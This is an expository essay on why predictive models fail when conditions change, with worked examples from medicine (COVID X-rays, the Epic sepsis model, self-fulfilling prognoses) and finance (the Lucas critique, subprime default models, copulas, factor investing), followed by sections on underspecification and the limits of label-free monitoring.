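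Training on data from many hospitals can help a model generalise. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published model designs on X-rays from 25 centres of Britain's National Health Service. The best model had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images from that collection and 0.78 at hospitals in Leeds, which had contributed no training data. Its AUC was 0.71 at a hospital in Granada, Spain.

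The share of infected patients that the network detected fell much more, from 65% in Leeds to 30% in Granada. A network can still rank patients fairly well while giving nearly all of them scores below the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, it would have detected more of the Spanish cases but also raised more false alarms. The definition of "infected" also differed. The British data counted patients as infected if they tested positive at any time from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after it, whereas the Spanish data required a positive test within 24 hours.

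Harkness and colleagues also found that the best network's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 when they removed Leeds patients with pneumonia not caused by COVID-19. The network therefore had trouble telling COVID-19 from other lung infections, and its accuracy would depend on how common those infections were, even if COVID-19 always looked the same.

Shortcuts can remain a problem even when the training data come from all over the world. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that mark where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery, using data from 136 institutions in 37 countries. Surgeons everywhere put their instruments where it is safe to cut and point the light there, so adding institutions does not remove the correlation between equipment position and safe areas.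 If an inexperienced surgeon moves an instrument to the wrong place, the network may mark that place as safe.

The researchers compared pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. An unbiased network would mark the same zones in both. Pasting pictures of instruments at random positions into the training images raised the consistency of the predictions by 4 percentage points on average and by 9 in the worst cases. With a similar method for lighting, the share of "dangerous" pixels that could switch to "safe" under different light fell from 5% to 1.5%. Neither method made the networks less accurate at marking the zones. The lighting result is encouraging, but the researchers had to identify each shortcut before they could correct it.

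### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though it helps them most because their tumours respond better to it.

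Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but raises six-month survival in the second from 30% to 50%.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC for predicting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

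Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises. Withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two groups, so tumour growth now predicts survival better. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

A model that helps patients can appear to get worse. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and that without treatment 50 of the high-risk patients and 30 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors start giving a preventive drug to the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 30. The model has helped to prevent 20 heart attacks, but its AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

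Calibration is a better warning sign than the AUC, but it does not show whether a model harms or helps patients. When a calibrated model gives patients a 50% chance of survival, half of them survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 30% of the patients with a predicted chance of 50% survive under the new policy, so the centre would notice that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model can remain calibrated after doctors start using it only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it just for patients on whom treatment has no effect, so a model that improves treatment also loses its calibration.

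Retraining on the new records would restore calibration without helping the patients. The updated model would correctly predict 30% survival for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to justify withholding treatment from them.

The formal results cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring models after deployment focuses on predictive performance, so monitoring could miss the harm.

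### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to warn doctors about sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients in that study but missed 67% of those with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies, covering 922,754 cases, and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

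Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers behind the 2021 study defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A model that predicts billing codes well can still predict the illness poorly.

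Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often give antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating their suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model without this help. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model scored 62% on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on those made before doctors ordered a blood culture, where guessing would score 50%. Epic replied that other organisations had found the model improved patients' outcomes.

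The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill.

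In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can adjust to its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version was better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers used only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which is a sign of severe illness. The new model therefore seems to do much more than detect that doctors already suspect sepsis.

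Even with these scores, most alerts are false because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the study developed it. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 of those 41 patients and about 160 others, so only 13% of flagged patients have sepsis. That share was 20% to 26% at the other three health systems.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's higher threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore needs local data to choose a threshold, even when the model ranks patients well.

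All four health systems in the study had adjusted the model to their own records, so the results do not show how well an unadjusted copy would transfer. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

The third limitation is that the alerts may have influenced the outcome. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so some correct predictions could have been partly self-fulfilling. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so this comparison cannot show how much alerts in general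 affect the records. The study also did not measure whether the model saves lives.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Models that kept working elsewhere

Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions transferred much better than its first sepsis model. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 at one site, and the meta-analysis of Epic's tools found 0.70 across five studies with 145,595 cases. This may be partly because hospitals can easily agree on whether a patient has come back but define sepsis in different ways.

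Some image models have transferred well too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs had AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. In their own study, a network trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, and one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither drop was statistically significant, although Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the study could have missed a real drop. But the NIH network scored only 0.695 at Mount Sinai, so its success in Indiana did not show that it would work at every hospital.

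Average results can hide similar differences. The review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* finds an average AUC of 0.794 when the models are tested on outside data, and estimates that 96% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. A hospital considering one of these models would learn more from testing it on its own patients than from the average.

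## Evidence from finance

In finance, the people a model describes can change their behaviour in response to it, and often earn money by doing so, whereas a tumour grows in the same way whether or not a hospital uses a model to predict it. If investors judge a loan by the borrower's credit score, for example, a lender who plans to sell the loan has little reason to check anything else.

### The Lucas critique

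In the 1970s, economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could not do this, however well they forecast. He wrote such a model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and kept F and θ fixed. But θ reflects decisions that people made while they expected the old policy to continue. If the policy changes, so do their expectations and decisions, and θ changes too.

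Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. Suppose people spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income. When their income rises, they cannot tell at first whether the rise will last, so they estimate future income from past income, giving each year half the weight of the year after it. If they also discount the future by 5% a year, Lucas's formula implies that they spend 0.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or 47 cents, of each extra dollar. If the government announces a one-off payment, people know that it will not last, so they spend only 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 cents, of each dollar. If it announces a permanent tax cut, they spend 90 cents. A model fitted to past data predicts 47 cents in both cases.

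Lucas accepted that the forecasters of his time made good short-term predictions. They often refitted their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which works well while θ drifts slowly. He concluded that their success was no evidence that their models could predict the effects of a new policy. His argument does not determine how large those effects will be, and he acknowledged that θ can also drift for other reasons, such as new technology.

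### Models that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to any model whose use affects the data, in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution D(θ), so each model faces its own data. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that θ* produces:

θ* minimises, over all θ, the expected loss(z; θ) when z is drawn from D(θ*)

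Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the extra interest makes them more likely to default. In one group of similar borrowers, the default rate is 4% plus half the rate the bank's model predicts. If the model predicts 4%, then 6% of the borrowers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 6%, and 7% default. After more rounds of retraining, the prediction settles at 8%, and 8% of the borrowers default.

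Retraining converges here because a change in the prediction moves the default rate by only half as much. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition for convergence, ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. For squared error, γ/β is 1. If the default rate rose by 1.2 points for each one-point rise in the prediction, the predictions would keep rising with every round.

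A stable model can still be a bad one. When the bank predicts 8%, its predictions are perfectly calibrated, and it cannot tell from its new data that another model would be better. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. If the bank predicted 0% and set its interest rates accordingly, only 4% of the borrowers would default. Its mean squared error would also be lower, at 0.040 instead of 0.074. As with the self-fulfilling predictions in medicine, the bank can discover this only by trying a different policy or by knowing how interest affects default.

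A bank risks money each time it deploys a new model, so needing fewer deployments is an advantage. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents algorithms that find stable points with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method, even if the data respond abruptly to small changes in the model. But in this example, stability is the worse outcome for both the bank and its borrowers.

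### Mortgages that lenders expected to sell

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. Through securitisation, lenders can sell their loans to investors instead. The share of new American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

Investors can check hard information, such as a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the house's value), but not the soft information a loan officer picks up by dealing with the borrower. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the borrower's job security and upcoming expenses as examples of soft information.

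Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Ninety have a 5% chance of defaulting, and ten, whose jobs are at risk, have a 50% chance. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns the ten away, so 5% of its borrowers default. A lender that sells its loans saves the cost of the interviews and lends to all 100, so its default rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. No applicant has become riskier, but a model fitted to the first lender's records would predict a default rate of 5% for the second lender, about half the actual rate. Investors who foresee the problem will pay less for the loans, but lenders that sell their loans will still skip the interviews, because investors cannot verify whether they took place.

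In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested this explanation on subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. Its inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6.1%.

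The errors grew as securitisation spread. The table shows how many percentage points the actual default rate was above the predicted one. For the last column, the researchers also gave the model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance.

| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Fitted to all earlier years | All earlier years, with later house prices |
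|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices therefore explain much, but not all, of the later errors. They cannot explain the errors for loans from 2001–2004, because national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made.

Several other findings fit the explanation based on lenders' incentives. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information matters most. From 2003, the errors were also larger for loans with little documentation. As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to low-documentation loans from the first years of the data and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread much further. The average error was close to zero.

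Interest rates also changed as the explanation predicts. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using other information. The range of rates charged to borrowers with the same score also narrowed. If cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, as one rival explanation holds, that range would have widened.

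The data do not show how much each lender securitised, so the researchers had to compare years. The sample also contains only loans that lenders eventually sold, even in the early years. Their theory allows for this, since a lender who does not know which loans will sell has reason to screen them all. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes the incentive more broadly, saying that lenders favoured loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggested a worse borrower.

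### Failures without securitisation

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main reason. Using millions of American mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, they fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on the loans from each of the other years. The table shows some of the errors logistic regression made in predicting the number of defaults on home-purchase loans.

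| Fitted to loans from | Tested on loans from | Error in predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −37% |
| 2007 | 2015 | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | −84% |
| 2012 | 2013 | +5% |
| 2012 | 2016 | −20% |

The model from 2012 remained fairly accurate because lending standards and the economy changed little over the next four years. Large errors appeared whenever conditions differed, including after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. A model fitted to loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults on loans from 2015 by 42%, even when it was given the actual later values of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment.

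The relationship between inputs and default had changed. Among loans from 2007, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the house's value. Among loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. This difference shrank by a factor of 20, while the overall default rate fell by a factor of only about 6.5.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit far more complicated relationships, usually did worse than logistic regression. This comparison may understate how well machine learning can perform. Kiefer and Mayock added artificial defaults to the forest's training data, then counted a loan as a predicted default if at least 70% of the trees classified it as one. They had tuned that threshold on loans from 2004, so it could easily give the wrong total number of defaults in a year with a different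 default rate. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but barely helped the forest.

These results show that a default model can fail without securitisation. They do not refute the earlier study, because Kiefer and Mayock's data start in 2004 and so cannot explain why models underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001–2003. Lenders' incentives and the economy can both change the default risk associated with a given credit score.

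### Loans that default together

Investors in mortgage securities also needed to know how many loans would default at once. An issuer pools many loans and sells notes with different claims on the payments. Junior notes absorb the first losses, so senior notes lose money only if many borrowers default. Rating agencies gave many senior notes their top grade, AAA. An index based on the cost of insuring AAA subprime notes fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

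The smallest possible pool has two loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior note loses money only if both default. This happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time if the loans are independent, but 5% of the time, or 20 times as often, if they always default together. The default rate of single loans does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

House prices are a shared cause of default on the two loans, because a borrower in difficulty can sell the house and repay the loan if its price has risen, but often cannot if it has fallen. Suppose prices rise in 90% of periods and fall in 10%, and that defaults on the two loans are independent once we know whether prices rose or fell.

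| | Prices rise | Prices fall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given loan defaults | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Chance that both default | 0.04% | 10.24% | 1.06% |

If all the records come from years of rising house prices, they show a default rate of 2% and no correlation between loan defaults. More records from those years would not show how the loans are connected, because they would still lack the necessary variation in house prices.

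Repackaging made the problem worse. Issuers pooled junior notes from many mortgage pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and sold the senior part of these as AAA too. Suppose each junior note fails if more than 10% of the loans in a large pool default. In the example, all the notes survive when prices rise and all fail when prices fall. They fail together 10% of the time, so combining notes from a hundred pools gives no protection.

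Banks and rating agencies often modelled joint defaults with the Gaussian copula, a formula that the statistician David Li applied to credit in 2000. It gives each loan a hidden, normally distributed score, and the loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold. The user sets the threshold to match the loan's default rate and chooses a correlation between the scores, which determines how often loans default together in the model.

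We can separate the formula's errors from those of its inputs by asking how likely it is that more than 30% of a very large pool defaults. In the example the true answer is 10%, the chance that prices fall. With inputs from rising years (a 2% default rate and no correlation), the formula gives practically zero. With a 5% default rate and a correlation of about 0.445, which reproduces the correct 1.06% chance that both loans in a pair default, it gives 3%. With these inputs it also gives a 1.5% chance that more than 40% default, which cannot happen in the example. The poor inputs distort the estimate more, but the formula understates the risk even with correct inputs.

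There is evidence that the inputs were also wrong in practice. Rajan and colleagues report that in November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. The earlier error was in the predictions for individual loans, so it would have affected any formula for combining them. Incentives contributed to such errors, because lenders gained by skipping checks that investors could not see, and issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. A better copula would not have removed either incentive, though summarising dependence in one number may have made it easier to sell securities that few people understood.

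### Applicants whom lenders turned down

Lenders' records do not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If a lender used only recorded facts to reject people, accepted applicants are as likely to default as all applicants with the same recorded facts, although there may be no repayment data on some kinds of people. If loan officers also used unrecorded facts, the two default rates may differ, as they did when lenders stopped interviewing subprime borrowers.

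*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem using a rare kind of data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the normal way.

Selection within this dataset cannot explain the whole gap. The dataset includes 18,047 rejected applicants, and even if all of them had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. The dataset probably leaves out many rejections, since Kozodoi and colleagues say Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. The random sample may also have come from a different mix of people.

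The researchers tried to improve the model by estimating how a selection of rejected applicants would have behaved and adding them to the training data. In simulations, this recovered about a quarter of the performance lost through missing outcomes, but the gains on the real data were modest.

Correcting the test score worked much better. Kozodoi and colleagues gave each rejected applicant a probability of default and drew random outcomes from these probabilities many times. They scored the model on accepted and rejected applicants together after each draw, then averaged the scores. Their estimate of the AUC was typically off by 0.123 when they tested only on accepted applicants, and by 0.011 with the new method. They estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by using the method to decide what share of applicants to accept. The method requires existing estimates of the default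 probabilities, such as those from an older model, but in simulations even quite poor estimates were better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

### Pandemic support payments

Government support can hide risk from a credit model, just as intensive care hid the risk of asthma. In April 2020, American unemployment reached almost 15%, which would normally have caused a wave of defaults. But Congress sent money to households and let many borrowers postpone mortgage payments, and the share of household debt in arrears fell.

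Suppose 30% of people who lose their jobs default without support, but only 5% default with it. A model trained before the pandemic would overpredict defaults while pandemic support lasted, and one trained during that period would underpredict them afterwards. The inputs also changed, because lenders had to keep reporting an account as up to date during an agreed pause in payments if it had been up to date before the pause. Two people with the same clean record might then differ in whether they could have paid. A lender that recorded who received support could adjust for some of this, but older data from ordinary recessions would not show the effect of support on that scale.

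### Factors chosen by correlation

Many investment funds choose shares by factors, which are characteristics associated with higher returns. One factor is value, a low share price relative to the company's assets. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) reports that an index combining the best-known factors has had a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its volatility) of 0.17 since 2007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

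López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, criticise how researchers choose control variables for their regressions. Researchers often pick whichever variables improve the fit, which can leave out confounders and bring in colliders (variables that both the factor and the return affect).

A collider can reverse a factor's apparent effect. Let a share's return be R = F + e, where F is the factor and e is noise with variance 1, so a higher F means a higher return. Let the collider be C = F + R + m, where m is independent noise with variance 0.25. Regressing R on F and C gives R = −0.6F + 0.8C. Including C reduces the unexplained variance from 1 to 0.2, so the regression looks much better, but an investor who acted on the negative coefficient would sell the shares they should buy. They cannot profit from C either, because its value is not known until after the return.

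In the earlier toxin example, a blood marker that the illness raised improved the predictions. A doctor can read that marker before making the prediction, whereas investors don't yet know C when they trade. A test that used only what they knew at that point would reveal that C was useless for forecasting. The test would not show which factor caused a return, which López de Prado and Zoonekynd say investors need to know to build a portfolio. *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* also gives a proof that badly specified models can cause systematic losses even if the reward for each factor is constant and researchers estimate its sign correctly.

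The evidence that such reversals are common is weaker. López de Prado and Zoonekynd list 26 cases from commercial risk models in which adding a collider changed a coefficient's sign. Only 13 are distinct, because each appears with identical figures in a long-term and a short-term model. They chose the cases as illustrations, and in several the supposedly correct regression explains less than 0.1% of the variation. They also identified the colliders with an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) points out that this algorithm assumes no common cause is missing from the data, and names hidden factors and changing conditions among the main obstacles to finding causes in financial data.

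Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, provide indirect evidence against the argument that a model needs the causal structure of a task to generalise. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts with no theory behind them, selected those that had predicted returns in the past, and compared them with about 200 predictors from published research. After the original sample periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their average return and the selected ratios kept 51%. Published predictors that researchers had explained as rewards for risk did worse than the others.

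Correlations chosen without any theory can keep predicting returns, though at about half their original strength. The returns also weakened after 2004, which other researchers attribute partly to the internet and to investors learning from published research. But an economist's explanation for a predictor is not a tested causal graph, so Chen and colleagues' results count against economic theory as researchers have practised it more than against López de Prado's method.

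A milder reply, CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), agrees that investors should use causal knowledge when they have it, but argues that correlations remain useful when investors cannot observe the causes or have no time to study them. It adds that even a correct causal model may need to account for the investors who use it, because trading on a signal moves prices and can strengthen or destroy the pattern. A fair test would select some factors by causal graph and others by correlation, then compare their returns over the following years. López de Prado and Zoonekynd's primer compares coefficients and fit, not the returns of portfolios built in these two ways.

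## Testing whether a model will survive a given change

Lenders and investors often found out only by losing money that a relationship no longer held. A test that revealed a model's dependence on unstable relationships before deployment would let engineers keep the correlations that will last and drop the rest. The ordinary held-out score cannot do this, because it does not distinguish between copies of one model that will behave differently once conditions change.

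### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Those models may have learned different rules. In Colored MNIST, colour was the better predictor, so a well-trained network had to follow it. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may produce a model that survives a change on one run and a model that fails on the next, even though their held-out scores are about the same.

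Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, which set some of their initial weights. The researchers tested them on 3,712 ordinary photographs and on 287 from a type of camera missing from the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary photographs, and the smaller number of images does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would have got different risk estimates from these two networks, and the ordinary tests would not have revealed this.

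D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network that classifies everyday photographs. On ordinary images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on pixelated ones. A result on a stress test (a test designed to probe one particular behaviour) therefore applies only to the copy tested, and an engineer who retrains the model has to repeat the test.

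Later work found that the seed also makes methods harder to compare. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical-imaging studies that had repeated training with different seeds. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they took 0.01 as typical. At that value, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. If one run of method A beats one run of method B by 0.01, there is therefore roughly a 24% chance that B is really the better method, however large the test set. The studies had at most 188 test cases each, so the variation may be smaller in large datasets.

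If many models have the same score, engineers may be able to choose a more sensible one. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried this with models that predict whether prostate cancer patients will live for ten years after treatment. They used a survey of five clinicians to help identify nine features, including age and tumour stage, that should only lower the chance of survival as they increase. A model trained on about 68,000 patients instead predicted higher survival at some of the higher tumour stages. They then trained a second model in which increases in those features could only lower predicted survival, and it had the same AUC as the first, 0.77.

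As the training set grew, the differences between the predictions of the two kinds of model shrank at first, then levelled off without disappearing. The clinicians had supplied knowledge that the records did not contain, much as a doctor could have told engineers that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. But Vallon and colleagues tested both models on patients from the same database, so they did not show that the constrained model would do better at a new hospital.

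### Choosing features from unlabelled data

Engineers often have inputs from a new environment before they have any outcomes. Zuo and Wang use these inputs to decide whether a model should rely on a proxy. In their example, C₁ and C₂ both affect the outcome Y, but nobody recorded C₁. Another variable, X, does not affect Y but carries information about C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + N

X = C₁ − C₂ + M

C₁, C₂, N and M are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the recorded cause predicts Y as C₂, so its error is C₁ + N, with a mean square of 2. A model that also has X can calculate X + C₂ = C₁ + M. Half of this sum is the best estimate of C₁, because C₁ and M have the same variance. The model therefore predicts Y as C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, and its error is C₁/2 − M/2 + N, with a mean square of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5.

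If a new measuring device adds independent noise of variance v to X, the error without X stays at 2, but the error with X becomes 1.5 + v/4, so including X makes predictions worse once v exceeds 2. If instead the mean of C₁ rises by d, the model without X misses the whole rise, and its error becomes 2 + d². The model with X misses only half of the rise, because X also goes up, and its error becomes 1.5 + d²/4. The model that uses only a cause is then worse, and its disadvantage grows without limit as d increases.

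Neither model is better after every change, so Zuo and Wang choose between them separately in each environment. They fit a predictor for every subset of the features, using labelled data pooled from several training environments. They measure each predictor's error in each training environment and summarise the inputs there by statistics such as variances and correlations. They then use these results to train a selection rule, such as a small decision tree, that chooses a subset based on the summary. The rule needs only unlabelled inputs from a new environment. For the measuring device, the rule could drop X when the difference between the variances of X and C₂, which is 2 + v, exceeds 4.

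In simulations with several kinds of shift, the method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. It did worse than always using X when there were few training environments and outcomes were very noisy (2.80 against 2.49). It also needs some training environments in which a shift has disrupted the proxy, and without them it did no better than always using X.

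The gains on real data were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle hire in Washington from four weather measurements, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression. Anchor regression did no better than ordinary regression, and invariant causal prediction found no stable set of features. A more flexible method, in which every coefficient can vary with the summary of the day's weather, did best, with an error of 30.37.

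That flexibility is risky in unfamiliar conditions. In the simulations, the rival method fell behind when there were five or more irrelevant features, or when the new shifts went well beyond those in training. In a study of incomes across American states, one version of it had an error of 24.11 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of those from the training states. Zuo and Wang's method, using the same summary, had an error of 0.89 there.

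### When the inputs give no warning

In the example, noise of variance 8 raises the variance of X from 3 to 11 whether it affects X directly or affects C₁. The variance of C₂ and its covariance with X stay the same in both cases. Because all the variables are normal, the recorded inputs then have exactly the same distribution. They cannot be used to tell where the noise entered, even though the best choice of features depends on it.

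| Change | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to X | 2 | 3.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to C₁ | 10 | 3.5 |

No rule based on the inputs alone can drop X in the second row and keep it in the third. Somebody who knows the laboratory has just replaced its equipment could choose correctly, and so could somebody with a few outcomes. An engineer with 20 labelled cases could identify the right row at least 98% of the time by checking whether the mean squared error of the C₂ model was above or below 4.5.

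The same limit applies to every monitoring system that does not use outcomes. Let A(x) be 1 if the system raises an alarm on a batch of inputs x, and 0 if it does not. Then

P(alarm) = the sum over all batches x of A(x) × P(x)

This formula does not include P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcome. If that relationship changes but the distribution of the inputs does not, an alarm that went off for 5% of batches will still go off for 5%. Monitoring the model's predictions or its confidence does not help, because the model computes both from the inputs. If default rates doubled among borrowers of every kind while the mix of applicants stayed the same, a lender that monitored only its applications would not detect the change.

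*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument, and experiments support it. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the researchers corrupted the outcomes in a dataset but left the inputs unchanged. Their monitoring system did not detect the change in any of five periods.

More elaborate alarms have the same weakness. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) retrain the last part of a network to change its predictions on a new batch while staying correct on old labelled cases. This is easier when the new cases differ from the old ones, so the alarm goes off when the retrained network does unusually well on the old cases. On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat existing alarms at detecting harmful shifts. But it counts a batch as unchanged if the inputs come from the same distribution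 as before, so if only the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the alarm goes off no more often than if nothing had changed, however inaccurate the model has become.

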